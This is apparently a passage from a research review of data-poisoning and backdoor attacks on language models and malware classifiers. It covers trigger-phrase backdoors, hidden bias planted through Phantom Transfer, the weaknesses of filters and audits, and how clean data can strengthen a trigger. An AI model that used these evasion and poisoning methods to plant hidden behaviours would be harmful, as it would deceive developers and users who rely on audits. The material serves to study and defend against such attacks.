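*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* measures influence more directly in models that summarise text. It estimates how much each training example affects the model's loss on 1,000 clean documents, then checks the most influential examples for signs of poisoning, such as toxic language or factual errors. It then adjusts the trained model to undo the effect of the suspicious examples, without retraining from scratch. This restored 85.3% of the model's original behaviour on average, and 78–82% when attackers adapted to the defence.

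The influence scores come from a model that has already trained on the poison. If the defender has no clean documents, the researchers suggest using low-influence training examples as the clean set. An attacker who can keep the influence of some poisoned examples low could therefore get them into the set the defender trusts.

### When the labels are poisoned too

Attackers can submit the files that malware classifiers train on, but antivirus tools often supply the labels, which seemed to give the classifiers some protection. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can also influence those labels. A small change to a file can reverse an antivirus verdict while hardly changing the features a machine-learning detector uses. The detector then trains on a file that looks ordinary but has the wrong label.

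The researchers chose 60 target files, half malicious and half harmless, and attacked eight detectors, several of them neural networks. With about 100 poisoned files for each target, or 3.7% of the training data in total, the detectors misclassified 92.1% of the targets on average. Their performance on other files barely changed. The researchers then tried six defences against poisoning, and the attack still succeeded 82.1% of the time against the strongest. Because the attack targeted specific files, these results don't show how well the defences protect overall accuracy.

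In the main experiments, the researchers labeled files with 13 antivirus engines they ran themselves. On VirusTotal, a public service that combines more than 70 engines, detections of altered harmless files rose from zero to about 26, enough for many dataset builders to label the files malicious. Detections of altered malware fell only from 52 to 29, so it would still have counted as malicious. Making harmless software look malicious is therefore the more realistic threat at present.

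### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published what were then the largest experiments on poisoning during pretraining. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

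The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage that adapts a model to particular tasks. The backdoor in these experiments made the model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

This differs from what the linear theory predicts for overall error, where the limit on how far a fixed number of poisoned points can move an SVM's weights shrinks towards zero as clean data grows. Clean data does little to counteract a backdoor because it rarely contains the trigger. The linear theory has a similar case. When a feature was always zero in the clean data and $C$ was fixed, a single poisoned point needed a length of just over $1/\sqrt{C}$, however many clean points there were.

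Overall error in language models has received less attention. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds gibberish or French translations to the training data of models of four sizes, then measures their loss on clean text. The 250-document result doesn't show how poisoning affects overall error, since the poisoned models still wrote normally without the trigger.

Later fine-tuning experiments mostly support a threshold based on a count, but the number varies:

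- *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts it at about 50 examples for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.
- *SilentCall* (2026) planted hidden tool calls in AI agents, using a model with 4 billion parameters. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000.
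- *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion, though it repeated the runs at most four times and those with the most poison only once.

Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

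### Why a small count is hard to filter

If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant, a filter that removes a fixed share of the data discards more clean data as the training set grows. Removing 5% of the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model would discard 13 billion tokens to eliminate about 420,000 poisoned ones, and would work only if the detector ranked the poison among the most suspicious 5%.

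Covariance filtering looks for the extra variance that poisoned points create in a shared direction, and this signal also shrinks as the poisoned fraction falls. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data lies at distance $D$ in one direction, it adds about $\varepsilon D^2$ to the variance in that direction. To double a variance of 1, $D$ has to be about $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is 10 standard deviations at 1% poisoning but about 790 at 0.00016%. Poisoned points no farther out than ordinary data would not noticeably change the variance.

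The filter also has to catch a larger share of the poison as the attacker adds more documents. If a backdoor fails when 100 poisoned documents remain, as it did in these experiments, the filter has to remove 60% of the poison when the attacker adds 250 documents, 96% when the attacker adds 2,500 and 99.6% when the attacker adds 25,000. A filter that caught 98.4% of the 25,000 would leave 400 in place.

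An attacker may be able to get 250 documents into a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that about 0.13% of attempts to add text to public web pages would end up in a pretraining dataset. At that rate, 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts, which the researchers think automated commenting could achieve. Developers' quality filters for web text did not appear to remove the additions.

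### Phantom Transfer

In February 2026, Draganov and colleagues tested whether training data can bias a model when no individual example contains anything suspicious. A language model with a hidden bias in favour of a person, country or religion answered about 52,000 ordinary requests as briefly as possible. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the favoured subject or show a positive view of it. Other models trained on the remaining answers, including models from different companies, still picked up the bias.

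The researchers then applied 11 data-level defences, including a control that removed 10% of the data at random. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the subject when they asked for its favourite, such as its favourite country. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Defence | Reagan | Stalin | UK | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 78% | 59% | 36% | 66% |
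| Word frequencies, compared with ordinary data | 84% | 59% | 36% | 72% |
| Word frequencies, compared with a clean version of the dataset | 84% | 57% | 34% | 68% |
| AI judge | 62% | 47% | 34% | 74% |
| AI judge that knows the attack and its subject | 68% | 55% | 32% | 46% |
| Another model rewrites every answer | 24% | 22% | 52% | 32% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 65% | 36% | 72% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 49% | 30% | 56% |
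| Isolation forest (a general outlier detector) | 68% | 76% | 32% | 50% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 57% | 36% | 56% |
| Classifier trained on real poisoned examples | 56% | 0% | 36% | 34% |

Spectral signatures did no better than random removal, but rewriting every answer reduced three of the four preferences by at least half. The classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin, although it identified the right category only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

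The word-frequency filter and the AI judge both caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset, so their failure on the Phantom Transfer data was not simply due to poor design. On that data, neither removed more than 6%, about the share they wrongly removed from clean data.

In these experiments, however, every training example was poisoned, so the clean majority that an outlier filter depends on was missing. The results therefore apply to a developer who accepts a whole dataset from an attacker, and less so to one who receives a few bad examples among many good ones.

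Mixing in clean data weakened the attack, and its strength depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 and 6,000. This may be because the preference has no trigger, so clean answers to similar requests teach the model to behave normally in the same situations. They can't do this when an attack uses a trigger phrase that never appears in the clean data.

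### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data doesn't always weaken an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model trained on only these lists never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 others, written for other users without the German instruction, answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not produce this effect.

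They use a simple regression model to explain how clean examples can strengthen the trigger's effect. Suppose the task has a feature of size 3 and the trigger a feature of size 1. Every poisoned example contains both, so its input is (3, 1), and its target is 1 because the behaviour is present. With slight regularisation, the smallest weights that fit are (0.3, 0.1), so the trigger alone gives a score of only 0.1. A clean example has the input (3, 0) and the target 0. Adding such examples means the task feature can no longer account for the behaviour, so the weights have to be (0, 1), and the trigger alone gives a score of 1.

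The effect also appeared in an image classifier, where adding correctly labelled digits without the trigger raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. The effect requires a minimum number of poisoned examples and clean data that resembles them in task and format. One of the language models also learned to answer in German from poisoned lists alone when trained on 100,000 of them.

A developer could therefore test a supplier's dataset by training a model on it alone, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by combining the dataset with clean data of the same kind. Testing a model trained on the final mixture is safer.

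### Auditing the trained model

Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers should also audit trained models, examine their internal workings and track where data comes from. When the researchers audited models by asking them directly about their preferences, an AI judge flagged something odd in every evaluation of a model poisoned with the ordinary version of the attack, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Their audits with Petri, an automated tool that questions a model over several turns, barely distinguished the two.

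They also built a version in which the preference for Catholicism appears mainly when a prompt mentions Reagan. Direct questions worked much less well on these models, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to use it. *SilentCall* describes a limit on this tactic. If the poisoned examples outnumber the clean ones, the planted behaviour starts to appear without the trigger, and an auditor can find it easily.
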